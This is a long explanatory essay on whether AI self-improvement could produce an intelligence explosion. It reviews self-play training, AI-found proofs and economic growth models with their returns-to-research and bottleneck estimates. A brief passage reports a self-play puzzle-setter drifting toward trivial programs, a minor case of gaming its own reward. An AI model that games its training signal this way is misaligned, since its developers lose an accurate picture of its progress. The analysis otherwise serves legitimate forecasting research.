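Games provide the clearest checks on a model's output. When AlphaZero plays chess against itself, the rules determine the winner, regardless of how the program evaluated either side's position. A losing move tends to become less likely in later games. Shumailov and colleagues, by contrast, built a closed loop with no such check, so a model learned to imitate false sentences about church architecture just as it did true ones.

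*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to programming. One language model both invents puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. For example, it might have to find an input that makes a given program return 12. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward for the puzzle is one minus its success rate, so hard but solvable puzzles earn the highest reward.

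After this training, a seven-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose by 10.9 percentage points, although it had practised only on code. A version specialised in programming gained 15.2 points. Across mathematics and coding combined, the method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had used tens of thousands of human-made examples.

The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training, since the model had already learned from a lot of human text. Larger starting models also gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Self-play may therefore be partly a way to make better use of what a model has already learned.

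Tasks with many steps are harder for a model to invent because it can't determine in advance which goals are possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), one model explores a simulated set of everyday apps and changes something in them. It saves the resulting state and writes an instruction for reaching it. A second model is given only the instruction, and software checks whether it reaches the same state.

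The first model also saves intermediate states so that the second, the solver, can earn partial credit. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so without partial credit the solver learns nothing when they all fail. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92 per cent of cases.

The agent trained through self-play completed 59.67 per cent of the test tasks, against 62.65 per cent for one trained on human-made tasks. The dataset containing the human-made tasks had taken five months to create. Self-play followed by training on human tasks worked better than training on human tasks alone, so self-play added something the human tasks did not.

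But self-play loops often stall after a few rounds. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that several systems peaked early and then declined. Absolute Zero's puzzle-setter tended to produce trivial programs that return their input unchanged. They argue that loops stall because the setter, the solver and often the judge all draw on the same trained model, which contains a finite amount of information. Practice can turn some of this information into skill as long as setting and checking problems is easier than solving them. Eventually the new problems are too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

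They recommend improving the setter and judge along with the solver, enlarging the model as it learns, and letting it look for outside information. Enlarging the model takes more computing power, and a model that uses outside information no longer learns only from its own output, so they concede a good part of the critics' case.

### How far a nearly closed loop can go

Mathematics suits this kind of process even better than programming does, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, whereas a program can pass all its tests and still contain a mistake.

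In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns puzzles that ask whether some choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, every method takes exponential time in the worst case. A cleverer method might reduce the exponent from n to n/10, for example, but the exponent would still grow in proportion to n.

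Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core algorithm without human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result has a formal proof in Lean.

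An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis independently, with an algorithm that has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. He also confirmed that the statement OpenAI had checked in Lean expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound. Someone has to make this check for any formal proof, because Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement.

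These refutations are strong evidence against the idea that a model can only rearrange what people already know. They are consistent with the data processing inequality, because the definitions had settled whether the hypothesis was true before anyone knew the answer. The search also wasn't completely closed, since Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works on topics ranging from satisfiability to octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A single discovery, however deep, doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on its own discoveries over many generations. Checked proofs are at least safe to train on, since they don't add false theorems to the training data.

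### Work that no program can check

Essays, business plans and advice have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks such as writing and research reports by having a language model grade answers against criteria tailored to each task. The models improved without human-made training tasks, and the gains carried over to other work. This counts against a strict version of the objection, which holds that self-play works only when a program can verify the answers.

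One likely reason a model can improve by learning from its own output is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The model can learn from its own judgement until it writes answers as well as it judges them. After that, the errors it fails to notice limit further improvement, much as in Yi and colleagues' theorem. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models revising their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and that flawed reflection can strengthen a mistaken belief.

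Better judges would raise the limit. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) proposes grading the reasoning as well as the answer, and separating real quality from superficial features such as length and style. It suggests basing these grades on sources that include expert demonstrations and feedback from the environment, both of which bring in outside information.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

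An intelligence explosion wouldn't require AI to improve at everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. In the paper's basic model, both benefit from better algorithms, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research.

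Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and let C₁ be narrow capability. With outside inputs such as human labour and computing power held fixed, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

(effect of A on the pace of progress) + (effect of C₁ on the pace of progress) × (effect of A on C₁) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. Suppose, as an invented example, that the direct effect of A is 0.4, the effect of C₁ on the pace is 0.8 and the effect of A on C₁ is 0.9. The total, which does not include broad capability, is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.12, so progress accelerates.

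For broad capability to accelerate as well, the benefit it gets from better algorithms must not fade too quickly. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in A reduces the elasticity of broad capability with respect to A by 0.2 per cent. The total for broad capability is then 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92, which is below 1, so its growth slows even while algorithms improve faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if broad skills run short of data.

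The economists suggest that a narrow acceleration might cover tasks that are easy to verify, including much of mathematics, programming and the optimisation of algorithms. Better algorithms might also learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage of data for broad skills. Once the model includes money, broad capabilities also contribute to further progress, because useful products earn revenue that can pay for more data and chips. The division between narrow and broad capabilities is a simplification, as the economists stress, and their rough calibration puts the present feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

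Only some AI research is easy to check. A developer can quickly measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but comparing two designs for a new model may require training both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are quick to test, and then progress slows until the other parts improve. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power, eliminating the computing power one of them uses only doubles overall efficiency.

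### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for facts that nobody has recorded and that don't follow from what people already know, such as whether a new drug is safe in pregnancy. Learning these facts requires experiments, and physical experiments can be slow.

This argument is weak for games, formal mathematics and those parts of programming where tests capture what the user wants. In these areas, a shortage of computing power or suitably difficult problems is more likely to limit progress than missing facts. The argument partly applies to tasks that depend on judgement, since models can improve at them only until they reach the limits of the person or system judging them.

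AI companies can keep adding new information to their systems. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real people's interactions with AI to become more valuable as AI text spreads, and companies with popular products can collect these records every day. AI researchers can also keep getting new results from training runs if they have the computing power and time.

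## Do discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them?

Even with plenty of data and reliable checks, AI research may slow down because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Better AI works against this by adding to the supply of researchers. In the standard economic model of research, two hard-to-measure numbers determine which effect is stronger.

### Jones's model of research

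The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to explain productivity in the whole economy. Economists have since applied it to single technologies, including chips, crops and medicines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a form equivalent to

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology (such as algorithmic efficiency), I is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and θ sets the overall pace. Like Bostrom's ratio, the formula divides effort by difficulty, but it is more specific about both.

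The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it grow only 41 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each advance makes the next. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29 per cent.

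With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slow down for ever. Steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps expanding, just fast enough for I^λ to keep up with A^β. In that case

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate it from two growth rates without knowing either exponent.

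### When the technology does the research

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for I gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. (In the general growth law, the exponent is 1 + λ − β.) If better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

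The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time.

| Time taken by | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

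Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. In the first case, further progress is 16 times as hard, but a thousand times as many AI researchers do 64 times as much useful work, so growth is four times as fast as at the start. In the second case, further progress is 64 times as hard and the researchers do only 16 times as much useful work, so growth is a quarter as fast as at the start.

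Discoveries get harder in both cases, so a critic who shows that β is above zero has shown only that research effort must grow to sustain progress. To rule out acceleration, the critic has to show that β is at least as large as λ.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known evidence that discoveries get harder. It compares the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind it. According to Erdil and colleagues, its data show US productivity growing by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing productivity growth by the growth in research effort gives returns of 0.27, and the paper's own central estimate is about 0.32. Doubling research effort thus raised productivity by only a fifth to a quarter.

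Thorstad cites a famous finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more labour and capital into research.

Even so, the returns to chip research were high. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for 43 years, which makes 21.5 doublings. If research effort rose eighteen-fold to make up for the fall in productivity, it doubled about 4.2 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors. If AI software had similar returns, the feedback loop would accelerate strongly, whereas with the returns of the whole US economy it would soon fade.

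The figures for the whole economy are also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues note that productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data are even consistent with research effort having no effect on productivity. This weakens the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't support the case for an explosion, because if research effort had no effect, adding millions of AI researchers would not raise productivity.

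### Thorstad's case against Bostrom

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. He notes that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He accepts that AI may avoid one cause of the decline, since it can master a large body of knowledge more easily than a person. But AI would still face the harder discoveries that remain, and even a slight decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

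Thorstad is right that discoveries would get harder for AI researchers too. However, the number of AI researchers also compounds, and in the first case in the table it compounds faster than the difficulty does.

He uses this evidence against Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The key assumption, according to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, is about recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system. Bostrom suggests that the capability of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months, and infers that recalcitrance has been "declining as the inverse of system power". If capability grows exponentially under constant effort, each further unit of capability must be getting easier to add. Once the system supplies effort in proportion to its capability, the rate of improvement rises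 with the square of capability, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

The inference holds only if research effort was constant, which it was not in the chip industry. If λ is 1, returns of about five put β at about 0.2, so correcting for this lowers the exponent in the growth law only from 2 to 1.8. Growth still becomes infinite in a finite time, so the decline in chip research productivity is too small to defeat Bostrom's model.

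Thorstad's better objection is that faster computers are not proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a review which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence has also grown this slowly relative to computing power, recalcitrance has been rising.

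Part of the answer is that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so exponential improvement looks linear. More importantly, Jones's model doesn't depend on a measure of intelligence. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, research effort doubles, however intelligent each one is. This argument holds only to the extent that more researchers can make up for the limited ability of each.

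### Early estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure returns in software research. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computing it needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. Fitting Jones's model to 255 observations from 2013 to 2024 gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. The returns were 0.83, slightly below the value of 1 under which progress slows, but the estimate was too uncertain to exclude 1.

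For each of four other fields, they had a single average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They began with very broad assumptions about λ and β and used the data to narrow them.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
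| SAT solvers (programs for yes-or-no logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes slower growth, and that estimate is poorly supported. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware speed had doubled every two years.

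The estimate also depends on the method. For Stockfish, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the result of the full calculation. This shortcut is accurate only when growth is steady. It overestimates returns when progress is slowing from an unusually fast start, and underestimates them when a sudden increase in researchers has yet to take full effect.

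Later work reused these estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, took returns of about 1.25 from them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, says that it and an earlier Forethought paper both "draw heavily" on a 2024 set of estimates, apparently the same ones. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than if each had collected its own data.

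### Eth and Davidson's two growth rates

The earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), examines what would happen after AI systems could do all of AI research without people. It estimates the returns by comparing how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, according to the paper, so the returns are probably above 1 and progress would accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range for the returns as 1 to 4.

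The result depends on who counts as a researcher. The number of people working on the leading systems may grow much faster than the number in the whole field, so counting only them would make the returns look lower. Eth and Davidson also discuss two obstacles that the basic calculation leaves out. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training each new system could take months. They think developers could work around both, since better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

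They also make an argument that does not depend on returns above 1. Soon after full automation, they say, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. In the slow case from the first table (λ = 0.4, β = 0.6), if efficiency had been doubling every year and automation suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, progress would become 6.3 times as fast. Efficiency would then rise about 23-fold in the first year instead of doubling. Progress would begin slowing immediately, but would not return to its old pace until efficiency had risen 10,000-fold.

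So even if λ is smaller than β, the world might still see several years of progress in one year. The condition determines whether the process keeps accelerating after the initial jump. But the example assumes that a hundredfold increase in researchers is useful without a similar increase in experiments, which may well be false.

### How much must each new model help?

Cunningham and colleagues look at AI research as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They ask whether it has reached self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three effects:

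(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and fill in the terms like this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research inputs. The returns to research are therefore about 1.
2. Across past models, the index has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
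3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort. This takes a gain of about 15 per cent per point, or nearer 17 per cent with compounding.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey Anthropic published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the true gain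 may be smaller. Even at 9 per cent, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48 per cent, which is not enough to sustain the next doubling.

This is reasonable evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average over that period, but modest changes to the figures used could reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, rises tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

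An average over 16 points can also understate the recent gain. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain came in the last five points, the gain over those points would be about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also report evidence that AI agents run out of easy discoveries faster than people do. In an experiment by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors were still finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Cunningham and a co-author had earlier compared this pattern to apple picking,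 in which an agent quickly clears the branches within its reach and more agents of the same height do not help much. A more capable model can reach higher, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a limit on what developers can gain by running more copies than of a limit on what they can gain from better models.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, builds this difference between number and ability into Jones's model. In the original, enough first-year computer science students could always outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI can contribute in two ways:

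- **Efficiency:** a given stock of chips does more work on the tasks that AI can already perform.
- **Capability:** AI becomes able to perform a larger share of the tasks.

Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he takes to be below one. Progress then keeps accelerating only if

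λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is Jones's, with η to allow for efficiency not rising one for one with technology. If only this condition holds, AI labour becomes abundant, but progress is limited by how quickly people finish the remaining tasks. If only the second holds, AI can do almost everything, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Dividing by β turns each condition into a requirement that a rate of return be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates to get growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives a return of 1.07, just above 1.

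Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software rather than more computing power. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. These estimates give returns of 3.45. The exact figure is unreliable because his estimate of how much work AI cannot yet do depends on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, the returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

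To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing all six inputs at random from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. The share is close to half mainly because his central estimate of efficiency returns is very close to the threshold. Lowering that estimate by about 6 per cent would bring it down to the threshold.

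The growth rate of efficiency matters more than the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The four estimates behind that rate differ widely. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance on science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. On its own, this estimate implies a 3.2-fold gain a year and returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate implies a gain of 9 per cent a year and returns of about 0.1. It comes from researchers who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They traced most of the progress from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help more as training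 runs get larger, and the lowest estimate excludes that progress.

This matters for a software explosion because a fixed stock of chips limits the size of training runs. If most algorithmic progress needs ever larger runs, it could fade once the number of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues counter that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of smaller runs.

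Tadepalli's figure for research inputs is also disputable because it counts only staff. When he includes computing power for experiments, inputs grow faster and the central estimate of the efficiency returns falls to 0.8. He uses this higher growth rate as the top of his range, but experiments have no separate role in his model, which probably makes an explosion look easier. Other simplifications may make it look harder, since AI in the model never does all the research and has no superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue.

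His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate how strong the loop has been so far, with people still doing much of the research, while he calculates where it would lead if recent trends continued and AI took over a growing share of the tasks. The loop could therefore be below the threshold now and cross it later.

### What only the companies know

The calculations rely on rough public figures because AI companies hold most of the data. Outsiders can estimate a company's total staff, for example, but not how many of them do research. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the computing power used to train models have been uncertain since 2024, which makes recent algorithmic progress hard to measure. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI models for their own research.

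Companies often leave a crucial number out of what they publish. OpenAI's 100-fold increase could mean that AI coding went from 0.01 to 1 per cent of its research compute, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. The two would affect the growth of total research effort very differently. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. According to Tadepalli, it has published only the overall shares, so he could not use the list to measure capability directly.

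More data of the same kind would be of limited help, because research effort and efficiency have tended to rise together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this informative but expensive.

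They suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If managers expected 30 per cent more progress from doubling researchers alone, λ would be about 0.4. If they expected far more from doubling both, a shortage of computing power would already be holding their researchers back.

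## Can one scarce input hold back the whole process?

In Jones's model of research, a million AI researchers count as a million researchers even if they have no chips to run experiments on. Real research needs several inputs, and more of one may be a poor replacement for another. A shortage of computing power could therefore stop AI progress from accelerating even if AI labour were almost free.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

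Economists usually describe limited replacement with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. For two groups of tasks it is

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, and X and Z are the amounts of work that go into the two groups. All three start at 1, and s is the first group's share of costs at the start. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the X term shrinks to nothing as X becomes very large. Output then approaches a ceiling of

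[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Suppose AI takes over 95 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5. The function becomes Y = 1/(0.95/X + 0.05/Z). If AI makes the automated tasks ten times as productive and nothing else changes, output rises to 1/(0.095 + 0.05), or 6.9 times its old level. A hundredfold gain multiplies output by 16.8. Even an infinite gain multiplies it by only 20, because the other 5 per cent of the tasks go no faster than before.

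In computing, this is called Amdahl's law. If many processors can share 95 per cent of a program's work but the rest has to run on one, the program can run at most 20 times as fast as on a single processor. The running times of the two parts add up, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Other kinds of work may have a different elasticity.

| σ | Output after a tenfold gain on 95% of tasks | Output after an infinite gain |
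|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | about 1,100 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | about 500 billion |
| 1 | 8.9 | no limit |

Varying the elasticity between 0.5 and 1 has little effect on the result of a tenfold gain but changes the ceiling enormously. Data from modest changes in inputs are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a millionfold increase in AI labour.

The ceilings in the table apply only if the remaining tasks get no extra resources. If everyone who used to do the automated tasks could move to the other 5 per cent, those tasks would have 20 times as many workers, and the ceiling for a σ of 0.5 would be 400 rather than 20. People can sometimes retrain for other tasks, but a company that is short of chips can't make up the shortage with surplus programmers.

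### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it ever did, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay or they will find other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In what economists call the cost disease, activities that hardly improve take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

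Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". As a caution, they point out that the fastest computer of 2016 performed more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as the wartime Colossus, yet economic growth had not accelerated.

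In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Eventually they do almost all of them, but growth is steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income. The goods that machines make have become so cheap that they account for only a third of spending.

Much the same happens when machines take over research tasks. A fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which raises the growth rate but does not cause an explosion. What would cause one depends on σ:

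- **Below one:** AI has to do every research task, and discoveries must not get harder too quickly.
- **Exactly one:** Partial automation can be enough. If machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, income can become infinite in a finite time, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough.
- **Above one:** Machines replace researchers so easily that accumulating more of them can cause an explosion without any further automation.

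Aghion and colleagues treat the last result as a reason to assume that σ is below one. They also consider a superintelligence that improves without limit, but only at thinking. If physical tasks are essential, its direct effect on output could be modest. Its indirect effect could be much larger if it found ways to make physical work more productive, but the laws of nature might limit that too, just as they prevent any power station from turning all its heat into electricity.

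### When the last weak links go

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back a whole process. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly. He expects the large economic gains to come late because machines first have to take over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that harm may come sooner, since an attacker with a powerful AI needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

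Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate the size of these effects with a σ of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Their calculation for the past is consistent with this. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, US private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth.

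Their forecasts let automation continue. Better machines take over more tasks, the extra output pays for more research, and research improves the machines. The long-run result depends on the last few tasks:

- If people always have to do some essential tasks, such as running a kindergarten class, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.5 per cent a year.
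- If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth explodes only if the feedback is strong enough.

They measure the strength of the feedback in the third case by

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1 − σ)] / g

where h is the growth of human productivity on each task, x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

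They try two sets of values. The first imitates US private business, with x at 1.7 per cent a year and Φ just under 1. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with x at 4 per cent and Φ at about 2. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

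The slow forecast is close to an explosion. With Jones and Tonetti's other values unchanged, Φ reaches 1 when x is about 1.75 per cent, just above the 1.7 per cent they use. The automation rate is also hard to measure. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in past decades. When they halve the resulting rates, their estimate for private business of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

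In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. The timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts also concern GDP, which could grow slowly while AI companies made very fast progress, because some weak links in the economy, such as kindergarten teaching, are not weak links in AI research.

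### Can researchers stand in for computing power?

The input most likely to hold back AI research is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli's model did not include it as a separate input.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does while the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ between labour and research compute is above one, plentiful AI labour can make up for the shortage of chips, and progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, as in Jones's model. If σ is below one, the shortage eventually caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion by themselves.

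To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58.

Their second estimate replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

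An invented example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to pay, and a company starts using ten times as much computing per researcher. The company seems to be replacing labour with computing very readily. But suppose its largest models now need ten times as much computing. Each researcher can then run only as many large experiments as before, and each experiment costs five times as much relative to pay. The company has kept running as many per researcher despite the higher price, so it appears unable to replace them with labour.

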